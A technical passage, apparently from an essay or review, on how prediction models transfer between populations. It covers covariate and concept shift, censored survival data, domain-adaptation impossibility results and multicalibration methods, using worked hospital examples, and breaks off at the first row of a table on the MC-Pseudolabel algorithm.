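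A further simulation added a hidden characteristic and a trial with 500 people. The target had the make-up of the observational study, and the trial's differed by a growing amount. The true average effect is about 2. With 5,000 observational records, the estimates missed it by:

| | No added shift | Strongest shift |
|---|---|---|
| T-learner, observational data | +5.00 | +5.16 |
| Corrected on the trial, ridge audit | +2.91 | +4.27 |
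| Corrected on the trial, tree audit | +2.89 | +0.57 |
| Causal forest, trial only | +0.05 | −9.51 |
| Causal forest, trial weighted for the target | +0.04 | −6.84 |

Using the trial alone is clearly best when the trial resembles the target; otherwise, combining the two sources is better than using either one. Oddly, the tree audit became more accurate as the shift grew. This may be partly because the observational model's estimates are too high and the shifted trial's are too low, so the errors cancel.

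This simulation is also a weaker test of hidden confounding than it appears. According to its formulas, the hidden characteristic can raise the average estimate by at most about 1.2, so most of the T-learner's error of 5 must come from the forests adjusting poorly for the inputs they do have. The trial mainly corrected for this poor adjustment rather than for hidden confounding.

In a case study with real data, Kern and colleagues used the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a large observational study and a clinical trial of hormone replacement therapy. They predicted the therapy's effect on systolic blood pressure from age and ethnicity. Using trial data to correct T- and DR-learners trained on the observational data reduced the bias in the estimated average effect, even when the trial sample was small. A causal forest trained only on trial data also had low bias, but with a small sample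 it predicted the effects for different women poorly. The benchmark was an estimate from held-out trial participants. The case study therefore supports using trial data to correct for confounding, but it doesn't test transfer to a new population.

### Patients who leave the study

In a survival study, the outcome is the time T until an event, such as death. *Censoring* means that the study stops observing someone before the event, so the analyst knows only that T is longer than the time observed. One common summary is the *survival probability* at time t, which is the share of people still alive at that time. Another is the *restricted mean survival time*, which is the average of the smaller of T and t. If t is five years, this is the average number of years that people live during those five years.

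Suppose five patients enter a study, and we want to estimate the probability of surviving three and a half years. A dies after one year, B moves away after two, C dies after three, D dies after four, and E is still alive when the study ends after five. Counting B as a survivor gives 3/5, and leaving her out gives 2/4. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator* includes her until she moves away. For each death before three and a half years, it takes the share of patients under observation who survive, then multiplies these shares to get 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.533.

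This is an average, and an audit needs a value for each patient. A *pseudo-observation* measures how much one patient contributes to the estimate. If θ is the estimate from all N patients and θ₋ᵢ the estimate without patient i, it is

Nθ − (N − 1)θ₋ᵢ.

| Patient | Record | Estimate without the patient | Pseudo-observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died after 1 year | 0.667 | 0 |
| B | Left after 2 years | 0.500 | 0.667 |
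| C | Died after 3 years | 0.750 | −0.333 |
| D | Died after 4 years | 0.375 | 1.167 |
| E | Alive after 5 years | 0.375 | 1.167 |

B's value is 2/3, the estimated probability that someone alive after two years survives to three and a half. Some values lie outside 0 to 1, but the average of all the values is 0.533. If nobody had left early, each value would be 0 or 1. For the restricted mean over the same period, B's pseudo-observation is 3.33 years. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) includes a proof that, with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a censored patient's pseudo-observation of survival time is never shorter than the time she was observed.

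### Correcting a survival model

In *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, Ye and Li run the correction loop on pseudo-observations. The analyst picks a time t and audits the gaps between predictions and pseudo-observations in buckets, as in MCBoost. The loop then corrects the bucket with the largest weighted error on a separate validation sample.

Their guarantee is universal adaptability with an allowance of B · Δ plus a multiple of α, where Δ is again the misspecification error. B is 1 for a survival probability and the length of the period for a restricted mean. For a restricted mean over five years, a misspecification error of 0.10 adds half a year to the allowance.

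The noise in pseudo-observations raises the number of records needed. Besides the usual term in 1/α², the bound on that number has a second term. This term grows at a rate that ranges from slightly faster than 1/α² to as fast as 1/α⁴, depending on a choice made in the proof. At α = 0.05, 1/α² is 400 and 1/α⁴ is 160,000, before constants.

The guarantee also applies to each time point separately. Pseudo-observations can rise as t increases, so separately corrected models might give a patient a higher chance of surviving five years than three. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (2026) deals with this for a related kind of substitute by replacing the estimates with the closest valid survival curve, which never rises.

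Other ways of handling censored patients can cause the audit to miss errors. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) criticises MCBoostSurv, another boosting method for survival models, for relying on the Brier score, the mean squared error of a predicted probability. In an artificial dataset of 15 people, the predictions appear well calibrated by this score, although the average predicted curve does not match the Kaplan–Meier curve. The paper instead trains a model under constraints that keep the two curves close.

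Ye and Li report that their corrected model matches or outperforms inverse propensity weighting. They support the method with simulations and a study of cardiovascular risk in two large cohorts. They stress that it is meant to be accurate in subpopulations as well as overall. But both methods use the same pseudo-observations, so agreement between them is not evidence that the pseudo-observations are right.

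### Why patients leave

Plain pseudo-observations require that when a patient leaves the study is independent of her inputs and her survival time. Ye and Li also assume that patients with the same inputs leave at the same rate in the source and target populations. This seems stronger than necessary, since their method doesn't use the target's outcomes.

In the source hospital, one-year survival is 90% for the young and 40% for the old. If half of the old patients, chosen at random, move away immediately after joining and none of the young do, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 84.4% instead of 80%. The pseudo-observations of those who left are also 0.844, as if they were average patients, although all of them are old.

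| Survival after one year | Young | Old | Source | First target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 90.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| Average pseudo-observation | 90.6% | 59.8% | 84.4% | 69.0% |

A model that reproduces the second row passes the audit perfectly. Its error is 4 percentage points in the source and 14 in the target, which has more old patients. Inverse propensity weighting with the correct weights also gives 69.0%. The guarantee holds even though both estimates are badly wrong.

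This case can be corrected because age is recorded. *Calibration plots for multistate risk predictions models* (2023) notes that if leaving depends only on certain variables, pseudo-observations are valid when computed within groups defined by those variables. Here, 40% of the old patients who stayed survive, which is the correct rate for old patients. Ye and Li instead weight each observed patient by one over the estimated probability of remaining in the study that long, so each old patient who stayed counts twice. This weighting requires a correct model of who leaves, and every group must have some chance of staying until t.

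Neither repair works if patients leave because they are getting worse. Suppose the old patients who left would have had a 20% survival rate, and those who stayed have a 60% survival rate. The true rate for the old is still 40%, but every calculation within the group gives 60%, and the estimate for the first target is again 69%. The source records would look the same if patients had left at random and 60% of all old patients survived. To tell the two cases apart, somebody has to trace some of the patients who left.

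## Rare groups, missing groups and shifts outside the chosen class

The bound α + Δ can be useless even when the source hospital has complete records and inputs and outcomes are related in the same way everywhere. The bound depends on which patients the source contains and which weight functions the analyst chose, and a target can differ from the source in ways that neither covers.

### Groups missing from the source

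Suppose the source hospital treats only adults, but 10% of the target's patients are children. For a child, p_s(x) is zero, so the density ratio does not exist. The model's predictions for children don't affect any weighted source error, so it can pass every audit of those errors and still be wrong about every child.

Software may not warn about the missing group. A logistic regression on age fits a finite score at every age, and the adults' weights look ordinary. The exact weights for adults would reveal the gap by averaging 0.9 over the source instead of 1, but analysts usually rescale weights to average 1. The weighting estimate then describes only the adults in the target.

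If a share m of the target has no counterpart in the source, the model's average error on the target is

(1 − m) · (average error on the rest) + m · (average error on the missing group).

Since outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the second term is at most m in size, or m/2 if the model predicts ½ for the missing group. If the estimated death rate among the target's adults is 0.45, the overall rate lies between 0.405, if no child dies, and 0.505, if every child does. Any error in the 0.45 estimate adds to this uncertainty.

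A lack of children in the source is easy to notice, but gaps are harder to see when there are many inputs. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that in many high-dimensional problems the source typically does not cover the target, so density-ratio weighting cannot be applied. Forty yes/no inputs allow about 1.1 trillion kinds of record. If all were equally common, two samples of 100,000 records each would have an average of 0.009 matching pairs between them. The analyst therefore has to assume that similar records have similar outcomes, which is not part of the covariate-shift assumption.

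### An impossibility theorem

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that learning can fail badly without such an assumption. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled source records and unlabelled records from one target. An analyst who does not know the target has less information, so the paper's negative results apply to her as well.

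Let H be a class of yes/no rules, such as "older than t" for every age t. Ben-David and colleagues measure the distance between two populations by

d = 2 · max |P_s(A) − P_t(A)|,

where A ranges over the sets of inputs on which two rules in H disagree. For age cutoffs, these sets are age intervals. One of their two theorems covers any class H with a finite VC dimension over infinitely many possible inputs. For every ε > 0, there are a source with labels and a target without labels such that, for every learning algorithm and all sample sizes, some assignment of yes/no labels to the inputs has these properties:

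- The distance d between source and target is at most ε.
- Covariate shift holds.
- With probability at least ½, the algorithm returns a rule that is wrong on at least half of the target.

An example with ages measured in days illustrates the proof. Suppose the source contains only people whose age in days is odd, and the target only people whose age in days is even. Every age interval then has almost the same share of both populations, so d is small. Suppose also that nobody in the source has the outcome, and that either nobody or everybody in the target has it. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no exact age occurs in both populations. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so its two error rates add up to 1, and at least one is ½ or more.

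Doctors would rule out a risk that alternates from day to day because of what they know about ageing, not because of anything in the two samples.

Their other theorem replaces the small distance with the assumption that one rule in H has a low error on both populations. Covariate shift is still not enough. Earlier work had shown that a small distance and a good common rule are enough together, and adding covariate shift to these does not improve the worst case.

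Density-ratio weighting can also make predictions worse. In a version of their example, source ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone has the outcome except people between 70 and 90. The analyst can only use rules of the form "has the outcome if younger than t". The best cutoff on the source is 70, which misclassifies only the 10% of people over 90. The target consists entirely of people over 90. If they have the outcome, as they do in the source, weighted training moves the cutoff to 100 and classifies everyone correctly, while unweighted training classifies everyone incorrectly. If they do not have the outcome, the results reverse. Odd and even ages can again make both cases consistent with covariate shift, and the available data are the same in both.

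These examples lack overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that the same phenomena would occur if the missing inputs made up a tiny share of the source. For any fixed sample size, that share can be so small that the sample almost certainly contains none of them. Suppose even ages make up a share δ of the source. The density ratio of the even-age target is then 1/δ at even ages and 0 at odd ones, and its distance Δ from a constant weight of 1 is 2(1 − δ). When δ is tiny, the bound α + Δ is nearly 2, which is uninformative because the error of a probability can't exceed 1. Universal adaptability therefore doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, since it gives a useful bound only when the density ratio is close to the chosen class, and here it isn't.

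In a later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) show that the problem remains under stronger assumptions. They assume covariate shift, a close relationship between source and target, and a small class of rules that contains a perfect one for the target. The total number of records needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these can be unlabelled records from the target, and the number of labelled source records need not grow. Target-independent learning does not use unlabelled target records during training, so it gives up this advantage.

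### Groups that are rare in the source

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the source and all of the target, so its density ratio is 1,000. If the model passes an audit of the group's 0/1 indicator with tolerance α, its error on the target can be as large as α divided by the group's share of the source, or 1,000α. To limit this error to five percentage points, α must be at most 0.00005.

A tolerance this small requires a lot of data. If the outcome rate is near 50%, the rate among 100 labelled members has a standard error of 5 points. A source needs about 100,000 records to contain that many members, and the observed rate will still be off by more than 5 points about a third of the time by chance. Reducing this to about one time in twenty takes 400 members, or about 400,000 records.

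| Group's share of source | Density ratio if the group is the whole target | Tolerance for a 5-point error | Source records for 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.005 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.0005 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.00005 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.000005 | 1,000,000 |

The mean square of the weights gives the same answer. For the 0.1% group, E_s[w(X)²] is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, so 100,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 100 unweighted ones. Imputation avoids extreme weights when someone uses the model, but the source still has only 100 relevant outcomes. The model may predict well for the group by learning from similar patients outside it, but 100 outcomes are too few to confirm this precisely.

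The limit on the group's contribution to the error depends on how much more common the group is in the target than in the source. If the group makes up 1% of the target instead of all of it, it contributes at most 10α to the error.

A very large density ratio does not always cause trouble either. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target has density −log(x). The ratio grows without limit near zero, but its mean square is only 2, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by about half. If the target density is 1/(2√x) instead, the mean square is infinite. Liu and colleagues' guarantees exclude this second target because they require the ratio to have a finite moment of some order above 2.

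*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) splits the error of a weighted estimate into bias from an incorrect density ratio and random variation from the sample. Its method trains a neural network to estimate the ratio, with a penalty on the mean square of the weights and an optional cap.

Liu and colleagues also cap the weights, but they start with a quantity that is easier to estimate, the density ratio of the target to a mixture of source and target. With an equal mixture, this ratio never exceeds 2. A weight of 500 becomes 1.996 and a weight of 1,000 becomes 1.998. At weights this large, converting back to ordinary weights would turn a tiny estimation error into a huge one, so they apply the cap before converting. The cap depends on the sample size.

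Capping the weights makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate then describes a population with far fewer members of the rare group. Suppose a group that makes up 0.1% of the source makes up half of the target. Its members each get a weight of 500, and everyone else gets about 0.5. Calculated from the mean squared weight, the effective sample size of 100,000 records is about 400. Capping the weights at 50 raises this to about 11,000 but reduces the group's share of the total weight from 50% to 9%. In the theorem, the cap alone adds 0.45 to Δ.

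If a hospital knows which rare group future users will care about, it can collect outcomes for another 100 members directly, which takes far less work than collecting 100,000 ordinary records. The audit can then test the group separately.

### Shifts outside the class

Even when the source has plenty of patients of every kind, estimates for a target can be wrong if the analyst prepared for the wrong shifts. After one correction for the first target, the constant model predicts 0.237 for young patients and 0.541 for old patients. Its average is correct for that target, where 30% of patients are young and 70% are old. For a hospital with equal numbers of both, its average is 0.389, but the true rate is 0.35.

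The density ratios of the evenly split target are 0.625 and 2.5, compared with 0.375 and 3.5 for the first target. The misspecification error is therefore

Δ = 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40.

The bound is 0.40, about ten times the actual error of 0.039. Since the estimate is 0.389, a user can conclude from the bound only that the true rate is below 0.79.

The bound is so wide because it also has to cover very inaccurate models. A model that predicts 1 for the young and 0.214 for the old has the correct average of 0.45 on the first target, so it passes the same audit as the much better model. On the evenly split target, its average is 0.607, which is wrong by 0.257. A bound based on the audit alone is the same for both models.

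Here it is enough to add the constant function to the class, because the evenly split target is a mixture of 40% source and 60% first target. This lowers the bound from α + 0.40 to α, and the model that passed both tests after seven corrections gives 0.353.

With more inputs, the analyst may not know which function to add. In one simulation, Ye and Li tested shifts that they had not specified to the algorithm, and tree audits did much better than constant or linear ones. One of these shifts multiplied the source density by exp(0.4z²), where z is the standardised second input, which made extreme values in both directions more common. Another concentrated the target around one combination of two inputs. They also tested subgroups, such as the 15% of records with the highest values of a score built from absolute values, a square and a product.

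A linear audit has difficulty with the first shift because the outcome includes a quadratic term, −0.5(z² − 1), which averages zero on the source. A linear model leaves this term out, and a linear audit of the whole source does not find it, because z² is uncorrelated with z when z has a normal distribution. The shift increases the variance of z from 1 to 5, so the missing term averages −2 on the target and the model's predictions are on average 2 too high. A tree can separate records with extreme values of z from the rest and correct their predictions.

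However, Ye and Li capped the raw weights at 10, which makes the test considerably milder. The cap affects only records with z beyond about ±2.4. These make up 1.6% of the source and 28% of the uncapped target, but only about 9% of the capped target. The cap also reduces the linear model's error from 2 to about 0.6. Without the cap, the weights would have an infinite mean square. The simulations therefore do not test regions where the source has almost no data. They support trees only for moderate shifts of this kind, not for the logistic shifts in the voting study.

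### The cost of a larger class

A larger class of weight functions lowers Δ for more targets, but it also makes an analyst more likely to mistake noise for an error during the audit. If she tests K unrelated functions on a perfect model, the largest weighted error will typically be around √(2 ln K) standard errors, which is about 3.7 for a thousand functions and 5.3 for a million. Testing a million functions therefore requires roughly twice as many records as testing a thousand at the same tolerance.

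Testing a thousand times as many functions takes only twice the data, assuming the new functions have about the same mean square as the old ones. Extreme weights require far more data. The density ratio of the first target has a mean square of about 2.6, while that of a target consisting of the 0.1% group has a mean square of 1,000, so testing the second with the same precision takes about 390 times as many records. An analyst can therefore include many moderate shifts of different shapes, but the number of records in her rarest groups limits how many extreme shifts she can include.

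She can also test a class on populations whose inputs are already available, such as regions covered by a census or hospitals that publish the make-up of their patients. For each one, she can estimate the density ratio and its distance to the class without any outcomes. If several populations are far from the class for the same reason, such as an excess of both infants and very old people, she knows what to add to the class. This does not show how far away the next target will be, but it is better than choosing the class for mathematical convenience.

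### What unlabelled target records can show

The target's inputs are available by the time someone uses the model, so the user can run several checks before relying on the result. The user can count the target records that have no similar records in the source, and either refuse to predict for them or report the widest possible range. In the two-group example, the share of old patients is enough to show that an evenly split target is a mixture of two populations that the audit covered.

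With forty inputs, the user can weight the source records by the closest function in the class and train a classifier to tell them apart from target records. If the classifier succeeds, the class does not cover the whole shift. The source hospital can then use its own labelled data to compute the model's error, weighted by the newly estimated density ratio. Under covariate shift and overlap, this weighted error estimates the model's error on the target.

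If the classifier fails to tell the populations apart, they may be close, or the classifier may be too weak to find the difference. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, even in simple cases. They therefore test only for differences that could matter for the rules being learned.

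Their algorithm receives labelled source records and unlabelled target records. It either rejects the target, or accepts it and returns a yes/no rule. In the basic version, some rule in a known class fits both populations perfectly. The algorithm must meet two conditions with high probability:

- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the rule is wrong on at most a share ε of the target.
- *Completeness*: if the target's inputs have the same distribution as the source's, it accepts.

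Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy soundness by rejecting everything.

One method compares the source and target averages of the inputs and of their products, up to a chosen degree. If any average differs noticeably, it rejects the target. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source labels and classifies by its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough averages match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the source also nearly agree on the target. With forty yes/no inputs, there are 102,090 averages to compare up to the fourth degree.

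This comparison would reject the first target, where 70% of patients are old instead of 20%. Klivans and colleagues have another method that can accept such large shifts. Suppose the true rule is an age cutoff, and the source data narrow it to between 64 and 66. All the remaining candidate rules agree about everyone outside that range, so the algorithm can accept any target with few people between 64 and 66, even one with many more old people than the source. It could also accept a target with children when the source has none, because the assumption of a single age cutoff determines their outcomes.

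The proofs cover linear cutoffs, decision trees and some related classes, and they assume that the source inputs follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a normal one. Some classes are much harder, such as monotone rules, in which increasing an input variable never changes a yes to a no. For these rules, any such test takes time exponential in the number of input variables, while learning without a shift takes time exponential in only about the square root of that number.

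When no rule is perfect, the guarantee allows an error of a multiple of λ plus ε, where λ is the smallest possible sum of a rule's error rates on source and target. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on λ. For the source hospital and the first target, the best rule predicts death for the old and survival for the young. It is wrong for 16% of source patients and 31% of target patients, so λ is 0.47. A guarantee this weak is of little use for predicting who will die, although a model that predicts death rates of 0.10 for the young and 0.60 for the old still gets the average death rate exactly right. Here λ is large only because deaths are partly random, but it would also rise if the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, and nobody can detect such a change from unlabelled records.

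## When the relation between inputs and outcomes changes

*Concept shift* means that the distribution of the outcome given the recorded inputs differs between source and target. The average outcome among patients with inputs x is μ_s(x) in the source and μ_t(x) in the target. These averages are equal under covariate shift but usually differ under concept shift.

Suppose the first target still has 30% young and 70% old patients, and 10% of the young die, but 80% of the old die there instead of 60%. The true death rate is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.59. A model that is perfect at the source still gives 0.45, which is 0.14 too low. In general,

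E_t[Y] − E_t[f(X)] = E_s[w(X) · (Y − f(X))] + E_t[μ_t(X) − μ_s(X)].

Audits and corrections can make the first term small. The second term contains neither the model nor the weights, so no class of functions of x can reduce it. Here it is 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14.

Inverse propensity weighting also gives 0.45. Weighting the source by age always gives a rate between 0.10 and 0.60, and it gives 0.59 only with weights for a population that is 98% old. An analyst who can see that 70% of the target's patients are old has no reason to choose those weights.

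The comparison with weighting nevertheless survives. For any weights c,

E_s[c(X) · Y] − E_t[f(X)] = E_s[c(X) · (Y − f(X))] + E_s[(c(X) − w(X)) · f(X)].

If c is in the class, the right-hand side is at most α + Δ(c) in absolute value. This bound assumes nothing about the target's outcomes, so the model's estimate stays close to the weighting estimate even under concept shift. Both estimates can be wrong by 0.14 without violating universal adaptability, as long as Δ is measured for the competing weights. Ye and Li describe multicalibration as a principle for reliable generalisation "under distributional heterogeneity", but their transfer theorem covers only covariate shift.

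### A variable that nobody recorded

The death rate among old patients can change even if nobody's own risk does. Suppose 40% of old patients are frail at the source hospital and 80% are frail at the target hospital, and neither hospital records frailty.

| | Share of source | Share of target | Death rate in both | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 30% | 10% | 0.375 |
| Old, not frail | 12% | 14% | 40% | 1.17 |
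| Old, frail | 8% | 56% | 90% | 7 |

Because frailty isn't recorded, the two hospitals appear to have the same kind of old patients dying at different rates. If it were recorded, the difference between the hospitals would be an ordinary covariate shift.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, trace several kinds of shift to such a hidden variable U. If U affects the inputs and the outcome depends only on the inputs, a change in U produces covariate shift. If U affects both the inputs and the outcome directly, the input mix, the outcome rate and the relation between them can all change at once. Rules can have the same effect as a hidden trait. In one of their examples, eligibility rules for food stamps differ between states, so identical households may receive them in one state and not in another.

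More source records or unlabelled target records would not help. The source's records show that 60% of old patients die, and the target's unlabelled records show that 70% of patients are old. Both figures would be the same whether 40% or 80% of the target's old patients were frail. If only the share of frail patients can change, the target's death rate could be anywhere between 31% and 66%. A small sample of outcomes from the target would help much more. Among 100 old patients, for example, a death rate of 80% would be about four standard errors above the expected 60%.

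Hidden variables are a particular problem for tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts such data with images, which people tend to label consistently wherever the images come from.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, measured how far recorded inputs explain the differences between populations. They used 680 studies from two projects in which social scientists repeated the same experiments at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they adjusted one site's result for characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology, and computed a prediction interval for the other site's result. The intervals failed to contain that result too often, even though the sites followed the same protocol as closely as they could.

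Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standard scale, the shift in outcomes given the inputs was often smaller than the shift in the inputs. Intervals based on this pattern had valid coverage and were much shorter than intervals based on the worst case. A user could apply the pattern once the target's inputs are available, but it is an empirical regularity, and they limit it to settings where sites differ through many small, chance effects. Their counterexample is a study of students followed by a study of middle-aged people. A hospital that specialises in frail patients would probably be another.

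### Label shift

In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but each keeps its typical inputs. Liu and Guo (2026) explain in *Learning under Target Shift* that this arises naturally when the outcome causes the inputs. Under label shift, the density ratio depends only on the outcome.

Suppose the outcome in the two-group example is a disease. In the source population, 20% of patients are ill, 60% of the ill are old and 10% of the healthy are old. An epidemic doubles the share of ill patients to 40% without changing these age proportions.

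| Per 1,000 patients | Source | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and young | 80 | 160 |
| Ill and old | 120 | 240 |
| Healthy and young | 720 | 540 |
| Healthy and old | 80 | 60 |
| Illness rate among the young | 10% | 22.9% |
| Illness rate among the old | 60% | 80% |

The label shift changed the illness rate at both ages, so it is also concept shift. A model that uses the source's rates predicts an average illness rate of 0.25 in the epidemic, but the true rate is 0.40.

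Unlike a change in frailty, this change can be worked out from unlabelled target records, provided that the shift really is label shift. Let v(1) be the density ratio for the ill and v(0) the ratio for the healthy. Then

w(x) = v(1) · μ_s(x) + v(0) · (1 − μ_s(x)).

The share of old patients has risen from 20% to 30%, so w is 1.5 for the old and 0.875 for the young. This gives two equations, 0.6v(1) + 0.4v(0) = 1.5 and 0.1v(1) + 0.9v(0) = 0.875, whose solution is v(1) = 2 and v(0) = 0.75. The weighted source average is then 0.20 × 2 = 0.40.

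For a numerical outcome, the sum becomes an integral over all values. Liu and Guo solve this equation with a penalty on complicated solutions, because small errors in the observed inputs can otherwise cause large errors in the weights. With N records from each population, their error falls as N to the power −ι / (2ι + 2), where ι measures how regular the density ratio is. For ι = 1, halving the error requires 16 times as many records.

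The unlabelled records can't show that the label-shift assumption is correct. A target with 30% old patients could also result from covariate shift, in which case the true rate is 0.25. But the records can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong. Under label shift, the share of old patients must lie between 10%, if everyone is healthy, and 60%, if everyone is ill. The first target has 70%, so label shift alone cannot explain it.

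### Weights that depend on the outcome

The source hospital's audits could cover some concept shifts if their weights depended on outcomes as well as inputs. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, develop this idea. The density ratio is now

w(x, y) = p_t(x, y) / p_s(x, y).

For the target with a death rate of 0.59, the ratio is 0.375 for every young patient, 0.56 / 0.12 = 4.67 for an old patient who dies and 0.14 / 0.08 = 1.75 for one who survives. Weighted this way, the perfect source model has an average error of

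0.12 × 4.67 × 0.40 − 0.08 × 1.75 × 0.60 = 0.14.

An audit class that contained this function would have detected the problem in advance. But correcting only the average would produce a model that predicts 0.044 for the young and 0.824 for the old. These predictions have the right average at both hospitals but are wrong for both age groups at each.

Wu and colleagues therefore apply the requirement separately at each level of the prediction. For every function h(x, y) in a class H, they require that

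E_s[(E_s[h(X, Y) · (Y − f(X)) | f(X)])²] ≤ α.

The inner average is the weighted error among records with the same prediction, and the outer one averages its square over all predictions. If H contains the density ratio of a target, the model's squared error there is at most

(the lowest squared error that any adjustment of its predictions could achieve) + 2√α.

The proof rewrites the weighted source errors as ordinary calibration errors on the target. If a model is nearly calibrated there, a rule such as "replace every 0.60 with 0.80" cannot improve it much. With α = 0.0001, the gain is at most 0.02.

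This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a calibrated model can still give everyone the same prediction. Wu and colleagues prove that, under covariate shift, a model can come within 3γ of the lowest possible squared error on every target, given a rich enough class. But for a model with m different predictions, the theorem requires a tolerance of γ⁶ / (256m²). For γ = 0.01 and ten predictions, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, far smaller than a hospital could test.

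### Rules that hold in every environment

The condition is closely related to *invariance*. Suppose the training data come from several environments, such as hospitals, regions or years. A summary of the inputs, Φ(x), gives an invariant predictor if the same rule for turning the summary into a prediction is best in every environment.

For example, two hospitals record age and whether a patient's file contains a note about palliative care. Their doctors write these notes in different circumstances:

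| Old patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate | 60% | 60% |
| Notes among those who die | 80% | 40% |
| Notes among those who survive | 10% | 40% |
| Death rate with a note | 92% | 60% |
| Death rate without a note | 25% | 60% |

Among old patients at hospital A, a model that uses the notes has a squared error of 0.13, compared with 0.24 for a model that uses only age. At hospital B, the error of the model with notes rises to 0.36, while the age-only model stays at 0.24. Age alone gives an invariant predictor here, but adding the note removes the invariance. The invariant predictor is therefore less accurate at hospital A but more reliable at hospital B.

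Wu and colleagues pool the environments and let H contain each environment's density ratio relative to the pool. They prove that a predictor that passes the audit with tolerance α is invariant to within 2√α, if different values of the summary lead to different predictions. Conversely, an approximately invariant predictor passes with a looser tolerance, which becomes looser still if one environment supplies only a small share of the data. Earlier work had shown that exact invariance is equivalent to calibration in every environment.

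An invariant predictor may not exist. In the frailty example, a separate prediction for old patients can't be right at both hospitals, because 60% of them die at one and 80% at the other. Neither can a single prediction for everyone, because the overall death rates are 20% and 59%. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) states the usual assumption of invariance methods that don't start from a known causal graph: for some subset of the inputs, the outcome's distribution given that subset stays the same however the other variables change. No such subset exists in this example, because frailty is missing from the records.

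### How large the class can be

With weights that depend only on inputs, the perfect source model passes every audit, so an analyst can enlarge the class without ruling it out. Once weights depend on outcomes, a larger class may leave no model that passes. If f is calibrated at the source, then

E_s[h(X, Y) · (Y − v) | f(X) = v] = Cov_s(h(X, Y), Y | f(X) = v).

The model can therefore pass exactly only for functions that are uncorrelated with the outcome among records with the same prediction. The function h(x, y) = y fails this condition unless the model predicts every outcome perfectly, because its covariance with Y among those records is the variance of Y.

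This also rules out preparing one model that stays calibrated under label shift. In the epidemic, the weight is 0.75 for the healthy and 2 for the ill, or 0.75 + 1.25y, where y is 1 for the ill and 0 for the healthy. Among people with a calibrated prediction of v, the covariance between the weight and the outcome is 1.25v(1 − v), which is zero only if v is 0 or 1. So no model with uncertain predictions can be calibrated both before and during the epidemic.

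Wu and colleagues prove that the functions for which a calibrated model passes form a linear space, spanned by the density ratios of the targets on which no adjustment would improve the model's predictions. A model that passes for hospitals A and B therefore also passes for any mixture of them. The age model works more widely than this guarantees, at any hospital with the same death rates by age, whatever its doctors write in their notes.

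For a given summary Φ, the space is the sum of two parts. The first contains density ratios for changes in the summary and the outcome that leave the best prediction from Φ unchanged. A model that passes for this part is at least as accurate at the source as that best prediction. The second contains ratios for changes in the remaining inputs, given the summary and the outcome, and passing for it ensures invariance. If the summary is age, for example, a change in how doctors write notes belongs to the second part. If the summary also includes the notes, no inputs remain and the second part contains only constants. Adding inputs to the summary therefore allows greater accuracy but gives less protection against change.

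In practice, the analyst has to choose the class. If the records come from labelled environments, Wu and colleagues train a classifier to predict the environment from the inputs and the outcome, and use combinations of its probabilities. This is propensity scoring with the outcome as an extra input. If there is only one environment, they assume that records with large errors come from an overlooked minority, and use

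h(x, y) = λ_M · (g(x) − y)² + λ_S,

where g is a simple model trained beforehand. This is a guess about future shifts, and it suits numerical outcomes better than deaths. If f itself takes the place of g and the outcome is yes or no, the function's covariance with the outcome at a prediction v is λ_M(1 − 2v)v(1 − v), so a calibrated model fails at most predictions.

### The MC-Pseudolabel algorithm

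Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, starts from an ordinary trained model and repeats these steps:

1. Round the predictions to a fixed number of levels.
2. At each level, fit a regression of the outcome on the functions in H. Its fitted values are the *pseudolabels*, which depend on both x and y.
3. Retrain the model to predict the pseudolabels from x alone.
4. Compare the squared error of the rounded predictions with that of the pseudolabels, and stop when the gap no longer shrinks.

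If the gap is at most α / B, the model passes with tolerance α for every function in H whose square never exceeds B. The third step is necessary because nobody knows a new patient's outcome when the model makes a prediction.

An example from the paper, with all variances set to 1, shows what the steps do. An input X₁ helps to cause the outcome, and the outcome causes a second input X₂:

Y = X₁ + ε₁, X₂ = Y + ε₂,

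where X₁, ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and normal with mean zero. The best source prediction is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, with a squared error of 0.5. It fails the audit for h(x, y) = y − x₂, while the prediction x₁ passes. With this function and a constant in the regression, and without rounding, the model changes as follows:

| Round | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
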